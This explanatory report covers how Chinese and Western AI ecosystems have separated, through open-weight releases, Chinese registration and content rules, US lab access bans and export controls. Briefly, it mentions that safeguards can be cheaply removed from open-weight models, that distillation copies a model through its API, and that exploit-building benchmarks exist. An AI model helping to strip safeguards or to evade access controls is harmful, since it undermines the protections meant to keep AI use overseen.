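# The Division of AI Development Between China and the West: Language, Markets and Open-Weight Models

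## What is meant by separate Chinese and Western AI ecosystems?

The United States and China produce nearly all of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers in the two countries work under different laws and serve partly different users, and American export controls limit which chips Chinese developers can buy. Yet most leading Chinese labs publish models for anyone to download, and American companies build products on them. Writers often refer to two AI "ecosystems", each made up of the chips, cloud services, data, models, applications, researchers and rules that developers in one place rely on together. Some of these have separated much more than others, so the phrase is misleading unless the writer specifies which ones it refers to.

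### How developers train and deliver a model

A large language model generates text by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training starts with a pretraining corpus, a body of text that can contain trillions of tokens. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, gives a figure of 36 trillion for one Alibaba model. The training software has the model predict each next token, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token more probable. Repeating this many times produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions badly. Developers then train it further on worked examples and on tasks they can score, until it can hold a conversation or write a program. The finished parameters, also called weights, are a very large file of numbers.

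To serve the model, someone must load that file onto specialised chips and repeat the calculation for every token of a reply. With a closed model, the developer or a licensed host does this. The user sends a request through an API, an online interface to the provider's computers, and gets text back. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their best models this way. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file, usually without the training data or code, and anyone with enough hardware can serve it.

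For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, downloaded the Chinese model from Hugging Face, a public repository for model files. Its staff ran the model on Nvidia chips in their own cloud servers and never sent a query to the developer. Anyone who runs a model this way can keep using it if the developer raises its prices or closes the service, and can keep confidential documents on their own machines. They can also train the model further and, where the licence allows, sell the result under another name. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that such derivative models are far harder to trace than telecoms equipment. It added that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to remove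 a model's safeguards.

An API allows one kind of copying, called distillation, in which a developer collects a model's answers and trains another model on them. This requires no access to the original model's weights.

Most people lack the hardware to run the largest open-weight models themselves. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.8 terabytes of chip memory at one byte each. Most of its users will therefore still go through an API, though the host may be an American company with no tie to the developer. Publishing the weights can also help the developer, because other firms can supply computing capacity it lacks. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity.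 Whoever runs the model also takes on the access controls, logging and monitoring that a provider would otherwise handle, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out.

### The Chinese labs

Five developers recur throughout the subject.

| Lab | Model family | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | E-commerce and cloud group. Publishes models in many sizes but sells some flagships, such as Qwen3-Max, only through an API |
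| DeepSeek | V and R series | Hangzhou company, best known for the reasoning model R1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi | Beijing start-up with a focus on coding and on agents, which carry out multi-step tasks |
| Z.ai | GLM | Tsinghua University researchers founded it in 2019 as Zhipu. Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax M series | Also listed in Hong Kong, also strong in coding and agents |

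The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) also counts the search company Baidu and the games and messaging group Tencent, for a total of seven leading developers. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also trains models. Z.ai has been on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which American exports need a licence, since January 2025, though Americans can still download its models.

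The top-ranked Chinese models are mostly open and the top-ranked American models mostly closed, but this pattern is weaker further down the rankings. OpenAI has released the weights of its gpt-oss models and Google those of its Gemma models, and France's Mistral has long released open models. Alibaba, meanwhile, has not released the weights of some of its best models.

### Layers, and what to ask about each

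Separation can occur at seven layers. Chips do the arithmetic, and cloud companies rent those chips out. Data go into training, and models come out of it. Applications, such as chatbots and coding assistants, put a model in front of a user. Research covers published methods and the people who carry know-how from one employer to another. Rules include export controls, registration requirements and the law on what a model may say. At each layer one can ask:

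1. Can people on one side get the other side's product?
2. Do they depend on it, in the sense that losing it would cost them dearly?
3. Are the two sides' products different?

The two ecosystems are often separate in one sense but connected in another. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to satisfy US export rules. DeepSeek had restricted access to Nvidia's chips but still depended heavily on them. It reportedly trained its later V4 model on Huawei chips, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), which would make the two ecosystems' hardware more different and DeepSeek less dependent on US chips.

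Models are almost the reverse case. In November 2025 the American company Deep Cogito released what Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) calls the leading US open-weight model. It was a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. But using a Chinese model doesn't necessarily mean depending on it, since a firm may be able to replace it with another within a day.

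These questions differ from the more familiar one of who is ahead. JPMorganChase scores the two countries on hardware, models, energy, finance and other dimensions, and concludes that the United States keeps a meaningful but fragile lead. Such scores reveal little about separation, because two countries can be equally capable at a layer where nothing crosses the border, and one can be far ahead at a layer where both buy from the same supplier.

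### From GLM to Kimi K3

Chinese developers were building language models before ChatGPT. CAISI dates the start of the GLM series to March 2021, and Huawei announced PanGu-α, trained mainly on Chinese text, the following month. GLM-130B, which Tsinghua and Zhipu published in 2022, was designed to be bilingual and trained on roughly equal amounts of English and Chinese. Baidu's Ernie Bot, a closed chatbot aimed at Chinese speakers, followed in March 2023.

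Before 2025, most Chinese AI companies did not treat open models as the default, and DeepSeek did much to change that. But Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, by Jin and colleagues' count. Hugging Face therefore oversimplifies a little when it describes the Chinese industry before 2025 as largely closed, with open models confined to research groups and niche uses.

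On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The company published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and explained how it had trained the model to reason. Other developers could now download a reasoning model, where before they had mostly used such models through closed APIs. Within months, several Chinese companies moved towards open releases. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, Tencent and ByteDance increased theirs eightfold or ninefold, and Moonshot switched from a mainly closed approach to an open one. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model to date, ahead of DeepSeek's models.

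DeepSeek V4 came out in spring 2026, and CAISI put it about eight months behind the leading US models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release its weights by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took K3 as a sign that the US lead had collapsed.

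Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published, according to a count by the commentator scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 above GLM-5.2 and well below the leading US models on hacking tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. This assessment covered only cyber ability, and K3 may well be closer to the frontier in other work.

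### The gap in late 2026

The best Chinese open-weight models remained several months behind the American frontier in late 2026. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This figure compares open with closed models rather than Chinese with American ones, and it predates Kimi K3. An earlier Epoch analysis, cited in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, compared the two countries and found that China had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

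The lag also varies by skill. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute put open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks in July 2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee declared that the United States no longer had a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. The committee relied on an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from five months earlier.

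China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. Such a figure depends heavily on the choice of test, as CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show.

| Test (score in percent) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025, school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
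| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench, building attacks on browser software | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Scores on the mathematics test are already too close to the maximum for any model to lead by much. PortBench is harder, and CAISI has never published its questions, so no developer can have trained on them. The Chinese model scored little more than half as much as GPT-5.5 on PortBench. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, which is a reason to treat its results with some care, but it reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks before reporting its own.

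Measuring the gap in months can also mislead. The usual method, described in *How far behind are open models?*, takes a score threshold and measures the time between the first closed model to pass it and the first open one. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The average leaves out thresholds that no open model has yet passed, so it tends to understate the lag. A lag measured on release day also grows with every month in which the side that is behind releases nothing better.

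In the autumn of 2026, a Chinese technology news report, 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026), described more than three quiet months for the country's models. It said the next one, GLM-5.4, was unlikely to overtake the American flagships, and pointed to a much larger GLM-5.5 expected in December. Z.ai opened GLM-5.4 to subscribers of its coding service on 23 November. According to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), the API would follow a safety assessment and the weights would be released later, so GLM-5.4 was not an open-weight model at launch. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. The gap was probably wider in November than in July.

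### Three descriptions of the division

One description of the division is that two closed blocs are forming. Chinese developers would train on Chinese chips, under Chinese rules, for users at home and in countries that buy from them, and American developers would do the equivalent. If this is right, each side's access to the other's technology and dependence on it should be falling at every layer, and their products should be becoming less alike.

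Others see a single contested market. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) places the divide between expensive closed models and cheap open ones, and quotes an investor who expects open models to eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries. On this view, a model's nationality matters little to buyers. The House Homeland Security Committee's investigation gives this view some support, since it found American firms choosing Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and good enough. Customers switching freely between Chinese and Western models on price and quality would be evidence of a single market.

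The ecosystems can also be separate at some layers and not others, and Jin and colleagues report a pattern of this kind. Researchers in China and the United States engage with Chinese open models at similar rates, and developers in both countries adopt them, but US patents rarely mention Qwen or DeepSeek, while they often name Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. They suspect that legal caution hides some commercial use. If so, the patents are better evidence of which models American firms are willing to disclose than of which ones they use.

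A partial split could become more complete if Chinese labs designed their models so closely around Huawei's chips that the weights ran badly on anything else. The division in hardware would then extend to the models, whatever their licences allowed. This had not happened with GLM-5.2 as of July 2026. CAISI ran it on Nvidia chips and got the scores that Z.ai had published.

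## How did China come to have its own market for AI models?

People in mainland China cannot easily use American models, although people in the United States can use most Chinese ones. The Chinese government blocks the leading Western services and requires domestic ones to register. Since 2024 the largest US labs have also refused to serve customers in China, and Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies wherever they are based.

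### Internet filtering and Hugging Face

If a programmer in Hangzhou builds a customer-service chatbot on a Western model, the program's requests must leave the country through a small number of state-controlled network links, where filtering equipment inspects them. This system, usually called the Great Firewall, can return a false address when a computer looks up a website, or discard all traffic to addresses on a blocklist. It can also read the site name that a browser normally sends unencrypted at the start of a secure connection, and then cut the connection. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the destination by sending everything through an encrypted link to a computer abroad, but China allows only authorised VPNs, and the filters disrupt many of the others. A determined programmer can often still get through, but a company can't run a product for millions of people that way.

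Although China had long blocked the ChatGPT app, developers there could still use OpenAI's API until mid-2024. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* describes this access as a backdoor.

In 2023 the block spread to Hugging Face, the American model repository. Chinese users complained of trouble from about May, and by the autumn they needed a VPN to open the site. Alibaba had already launched a domestic alternative, ModelScope, in November 2022 with the China Computer Federation, a professional society. After the block, ModelScope became a standard place for developers in China to download models. Volunteers also run mirror sites that copy files from Hugging Face.

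Many Chinese labs now upload the same weights to both repositories, and Western open-weight models such as Meta's Llama reach China through ModelScope and the mirrors. The block therefore separated developers, who now discuss and share work on different sites, more than it separated the open models.

### The 2023 measures

Even if the programmer gets hold of a Western model, Chinese law restricts what the finished chatbot can do. Seven government departments issued interim measures on generative AI in July 2023, effective 15 August. According to AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the mainland public, including through an API. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion or separatism, or that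 harms the nation's image. They are legally responsible, as producers, for whatever the model generates. When they find illegal output, they must stop it, correct the model (for instance by further training) and report the matter.

Chinese officials have little direct power over a company in San Francisco, so the measures let the internet regulator ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules. In practice, this means blocking them.

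The law firm Han Kun (2023) noted an exemption for research and internal applications. The Hangzhou programmer could download Llama and use it to summarise an employer's files without registering anything, because the obligations begin when the public can use the service.

A foreign company can also register a service in China, subject to the rules on foreign investment, and Apple has done so. A headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, completed registration for use on iPads and laptops as well. But Apple did not use an American model for everything. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in February 2025 that Apple had chosen Alibaba's AI for its phones in China.

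### What service registration requires

The registration duty covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general-purpose chatbots. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the provider files its algorithm with the central internet regulator and separately registers the generative AI service itself through the provincial office.

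Before registering, the provider assesses its own training data and model under a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The provider samples each source of training data before collecting from it, and must reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It samples again after collection, then filters all the data with keyword lists, classifiers or manual checks. It must combine any foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio.

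The model is then tested with questions about 31 types of risk. Eight concern political and public order, and nine concern discrimination. Most of the others concern commercial violations or harm to individuals' rights, and two cover inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90 percent contain none of the 31 risks |
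| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5 percent |

A lab can't pass if its model refuses every sensitive question. The model should answer some of them, including questions on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so developers have a reason to train their models to give acceptable answers.

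The standard leaves room for judgement because it has no official question list and gives its refusal thresholds in an appendix marked "for reference". The organisations that drafted it included regulated firms such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter rules, including those on copyrighted training data, while Chinese firms compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

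Providers' obligations continue after launch. Under the assessment guidance, they should keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords, update it weekly, and prepare new test questions every month. They must also monitor what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited material.

GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing cut the average registration time to two months by giving companies individual guidance. Our hypothetical programmer could avoid most of the registration work by choosing a registered Chinese model, because applications that only call such a model through its API go through a lighter procedure with the local regulator. An application built on Claude or GPT can't use this procedure unless someone has already registered a service based on that model.

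The register has grown quickly. The figures below come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Date | Registered services |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
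| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 |

Another 955 applications had completed the lighter procedure by the end of October 2026. Each must display the name and registration number of the model behind it. One company can register several services, so the table does not show how many developers there are. It also leaves out unregistered products. In July 2026 *人工智能月刊* (2026), from the law firm Merits & Tree, reported that a government campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in its first phase. Some of these may have registered and then broken other rules, but the register held far fewer than 14,000 entries, so many must have reached users without registering.

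Service registration governs what a company offers inside China. A lab that wants to license its technology abroad needs a separate export registration, the subject of *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

### The US labs withdraw

In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their access to its API from July. It was enforcing an existing policy, since China had never been on its list of supported countries. A spokeswoman told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that the company was taking "additional steps to block API traffic" from unsupported regions, but OpenAI gave no specific reason. Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) quickly posted notices inviting OpenAI's Chinese customers to switch.

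Anthropic went further on 4 September 2025. Its services were already unavailable in China, but Chinese companies were using them through foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced a ban on any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever the organisation operates. Anthropic explained that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also worried that they would use Claude to build military applications or to train competing models by distillation. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an executive expected the rule to cost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars".

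OpenAI and Google did not follow. In July 2026 both confirmed that they supplied the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having possible military ties, but the sales were legal. InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026) adds that OpenAI serves Chinese-owned firms only in places where it can monitor them, and that in June it cut off users linked to Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation. Google relied on terms of service that forbid distillation, and conceded that customers can easily get around a restriction based only on geography.

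Anthropic has had trouble with evasion too. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes new detection measures after reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Under a policy that took effect on 12 November 2026, Anthropic can refuse access because of a user's location or a company's ownership, and it checks identity when it detects access from an unsupported region. At first, some users lost their accounts after verifying with a Chinese passport while others could still use Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

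Companies made these decisions, but in June 2026 the US government intervened directly. It ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company responded by disabling both for all customers (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

### Users, assistants and prices

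Western labs cannot serve the Chinese market, which had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, more than 42 percent of the population, according to official figures in *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026). That was 141.7 percent more than a year earlier, which implies about 249 million users at the end of 2024.

Figures from companies and regulators are often much higher because they count accounts. Cui reports more than 600 million registered users for the same date in 2024. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) gives 1.439 billion for the leading models from Beijing alone, slightly more than China's population.

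ByteDance's Doubao is probably the best-known assistant. In 2026 the Hurun Research Institute ranked it first among eight Chinese AI brands and valued the brand at 8.5 billion yuan ($1.26 billion), according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI-generated content emerges as industry on China brands list* (2026). The ranking measures brand value rather than use, and Doubao's value is small by the standards of Chinese consumer brands. The same list valued the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai at 700 billion yuan. Doubao's rivals include Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao and DeepSeek's own app.

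Several of these assistants belong to companies that already run many of the online services people use every day. Tencent owns WeChat, a "super-app" that combines messaging, payments and thousands of small programs from other businesses. In February 2025 Tencent began adding DeepSeek's R1 to WeChat's search, so a model from an outside lab can also reach users through the app. In January 2026 Alibaba connected its Qwen assistant to its shopping site Taobao and its affiliate's payment service Alipay, which lets people order and pay inside a conversation. A foreign developer would need agreements with these competitors to connect its assistant to the same services.

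Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance also have cloud businesses that rent out servers and sell access to models. Some invest in the independent labs, as Tencent has in Z.ai. The Chinese companies have much less to spend than their American counterparts. Luong puts capital spending on AI by four US technology companies at $350 billion or more in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. Bank of America's estimate for China was as high as $98 billion.

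Chinese models are cheap. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both scored the same on a widely used index of ability. Luong attributes the low prices partly to Chinese consumers' reluctance to pay for software. Competition presumably contributes too. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in six months.

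The Chinese state subsidises API access to models and the purchase of licences to pre-trained models. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity costs by up to half. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+ Initiative", which promotes the use of AI in industry, science and public services. Its targets for the adoption of AI agents and smart devices are 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Such targets create customers for domestic labs, since hospitals and ministries in China have few foreign models to choose from.

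### Did the barriers create the Chinese labs?

The dates rule out the simplest version of this claim. Z.ai and Huawei were both building language models in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so blocking it can't have prompted them to start. All five of the labs introduced earlier were already training models when OpenAI cut off China's access to its API in 2024.

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu grew in an internet market protected by China's firewall, and they later had the money, engineers and data centres to build or finance language models. But protection explains only part of their success. Baidu had already led Chinese search for years when Google, its strongest competitor, closed its censored Chinese site in March 2010 after refusing to go on censoring results. Google had about a third of the market at the time.

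Social media gives the protection argument more support. China blocked Facebook and Twitter in mid-2009, and Sina launched Weibo, a Twitter-like service, that August. The evidence is still mixed, because Tencent's QQ had dominated Chinese messaging for years before the block. In online shopping, eBay faced no comparable block and still lost to Taobao.

Naver in South Korea and Yandex in Russia both led their home search markets while Google was free to compete, so a local company can succeed without a firewall. However, a large population does not guarantee a strong local competitor. India has about as many people as China and has not blocked ChatGPT, and no Indian lab yet competes with the leading Chinese ones. India also lacks internet companies as rich as Alibaba or Tencent, so comparing the two countries can't isolate the effect of China's barriers.

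Search engines may be a poor guide to AI in one respect, because Naver and Baidu benefited from knowing local websites and habits, whereas American language models already work well in Chinese. Chinese demand for these models has continued despite every restriction so far. Developers used OpenAI's API while they could, and Chinese groups with good models of their own were still obtaining Claude through foreign subsidiaries in 2026. If Western models were freely available, they would probably attract a large share of China's programmers and businesses, who can switch suppliers easily. Doubao and Yuanbao would be less at risk, because their owners control the apps that people already use.

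The barriers therefore seem to have enlarged the Chinese labs' home market without being the reason the labs exist. The history of DeepSeek suggests that protection was not essential. A hedge fund financed DeepSeek, which became famous by releasing a model that foreigners could compare directly with OpenAI's.

Removing only one side's restrictions would change little now. If Anthropic and OpenAI accepted Chinese customers, they would still have to pass China's content tests before offering a chatbot to the public. Google gave up its Chinese search site over a similar demand. Anthropic would still refuse to serve China even if the country lifted its filters.

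## Why do Chinese labs release their model weights?

When a lab publishes its model's weights, any cloud company can sell the model, often without paying the lab. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this by keeping their best models closed. Several motives could explain why most leading Chinese labs accept the lost revenue, and the importance of each motive varies by company. For example, Alibaba can also earn money from its data centres and shopping business, while Moonshot has little to sell except Kimi.

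### Too little compute and too little trust

Every reply takes computing time, so a lab with few chips has to divide them between serving users and training its next model. Releasing the weights lets other companies host the model and take over some of the serving. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent as much compute as the United States. *Kimi's Tightrope* (Interconnected) concludes that Moonshot, which had to suspend new subscriptions after launching Kimi K3, almost certainly needs other providers to meet demand.

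However, a lab short of chips could license a closed model to a few cloud companies, as Anthropic does with Amazon. The shortage therefore explains why a lab wants other companies to host its model, but not why it gives them the model for free.

Chinese labs release their weights partly because of distrust abroad. Many foreign companies will not send their data to a Chinese API, but they may run a Chinese model on their own servers. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, told an interviewer in 2025 that Americans "just don't accept your API". Li also said that Z.ai's flagship model was closed in 2024, but that DeepSeek's R1 convinced its managers that a company could become famous for an open model and still earn money from its own API. According to Interconnected, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to release the weights of later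 ones.

These two reversals are the best evidence for any of the motives, because both companies had tried keeping their weights closed. They also fit the position of a lab that is behind, since developers have little reason to pay for the fifth-best closed model but may well try the best free one. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that many Chinese labs had started by building on Meta's open-weight models, so the practice was already familiar.

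### Investors, cloud customers and rivals' prices

An open model also works as an advertisement. Engineers and investors can test it, and Luong argues that this helps new labs recruit staff and raise capital. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its share price doubled on the first day. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that in October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing. But investors may have been paying for the quality of the models rather than their openness. A fair test would compare these labs with an equally capable Chinese start-up that had kept its models closed.

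Cloud companies can profit from free models more directly. Most businesses don't want to install and maintain a large model, so they rent a server with the model already running. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, compares this to staying in a hotel instead of building one, in *China's AI firms scaled up on open source models*. The free model attracts customers, who then pay for the servers. Alibaba has invested heavily in the infrastructure for this business. It designs its own AI chips and aims to build 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, according to Сизов (2026), in *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*. Baidu has a similar plan to connect its open models to its own chips and development software, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026).

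This motive doesn't explain the start-ups' releases well, because they have no large cloud business. Releasing weights can even hurt them. BestHub, a site for developers, describes how the cloud arms of ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu sold cheap coding subscriptions based on open models, undercutting the labs that had trained them.

Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) adds the more aggressive motive of damaging American labs' revenue. Once the weights are public, any host can serve the model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of renting chips. A closed lab with a similar model then has to cut its price or lose customers. When R1 came out, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for it, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

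Pushing down prices is probably not the main reason a single start-up releases its weights, although the pressure on prices is real. Moonshot would bear the whole cost of giving a model away, while every competitor of OpenAI would share the benefit. Moonshot also charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and far above the prices of most Chinese models. The Chinese government has a better reason than any one company to welcome lower American profits.

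### The two loops

In *Two Loops*, Luong argues that the benefits of openness build on themselves in two ways. In the first loop, which is digital, developers adapt a lab's published model and labs build on the results, which makes the next models better and attracts more developers. ByteDance and DeepSeek, for instance, both adapted Alibaba models without having to pay to train a base model from scratch. ByteDance took a small model that handles images and video and trained it further to write video captions, and the result was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. DeepSeek trained another Alibaba model on reasoning generated by its R1 model and reported that the result beat OpenAI's o1-mini.

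The second loop takes place in factories, warehouses and robots. Small open models are cheap enough to install there, and the equipment produces data that can't be collected from the internet. Companies can use this data to train better models, which they then install more widely. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where cameras and AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. A small inspection model doesn't need the most advanced chips, so US export controls do little to slow this loop. Luong considers the two loops together the most serious long-term challenge to the American lead.

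Good evidence supports the first loop, but the original lab probably gets less back than the word "loop" suggests. Alibaba can't see what a German company types into its own copy of Qwen, whereas the host of a closed model handles every request and can learn from users' corrections. Alibaba mainly gets back what outsiders choose to publish, which American labs can also read.

The second loop is closer to a forecast. The Guangdong factory saved money, but Luong gives no case in which a lab used a factory's data to build a better general model. A manufacturer has little reason to give such data to a supplier that also serves its competitors. Luong also notes obstacles, including a data security law that limits sharing. In April 2025, Z.ai's cofounder Tang Jie described China's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered".

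### Did US export controls push China towards openness?

Jin and colleagues argue that American restrictions may have encouraged the open ecosystem that now competes with American labs. Chinese developers who can't be sure of getting advanced chips or foreign APIs have more reason to value models they can run and modify themselves. If they are right, the restrictions strengthened Chinese AI in this respect, even though they also slowed it.

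To test this, they counted forks, the copies developers make of a software project on GitHub, in the five weeks before and after each of four US policy events between August 2022 and December 2024. Three of these events tightened export controls. Weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the series they associate with China and by 0.012 in the American series. They also compared these projects with others unrelated to language models, to allow for general changes in activity on GitHub.

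The weak point is how they tell the two countries apart. They did not know where the developers were, so they sorted forks by time of day, counting those made in the first 18 hours as Chinese and those made in the last six as American. GitHub's public records normally use Universal Time. On that clock, the "Chinese" hours include the whole European working day and the morning on the US east coast, so some of the apparent Chinese response may have come from developers in Europe or the US.

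The last of the four windows runs from 2 December 2024 into early January, and DeepSeek published V3 in late December. A popular new model could have raised forking by itself.

Forks are also indirect evidence about the labs, because they count developers copying projects, which may well be American, rather than labs publishing models. Jin and colleagues do show a change in research. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese papers on compression, efficient inference and similar techniques increased relative to American ones. But they compare numbers of papers rather than shares of each country's AI papers, so the general growth of Chinese AI research would produce the same pattern.

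Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and their data can't support more than that. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 controls, so it is hard for any before-and-after comparison to separate their effects. The controls alone do not seem to have been enough to make labs release their weights, since Baidu, Moonshot and Z.ai still favoured closed flagship models in 2024 and turned to open ones after R1. The chip shortage probably made openness attractive, and DeepSeek's success then persuaded the others to try it.

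### Beijing's role

Luong describes Chinese openness as "state-directed". China's 2017 national AI plan promoted open-source platforms, and later plans repeated the aim. Governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI. According to Epoch AI's data, the number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, and Luong links the increase to state funding and policy.

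The state has its own reasons to want weights published. Cheung and Wang point out that published weights let Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to the leading models. Ministries, banks and the army can also run a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off.

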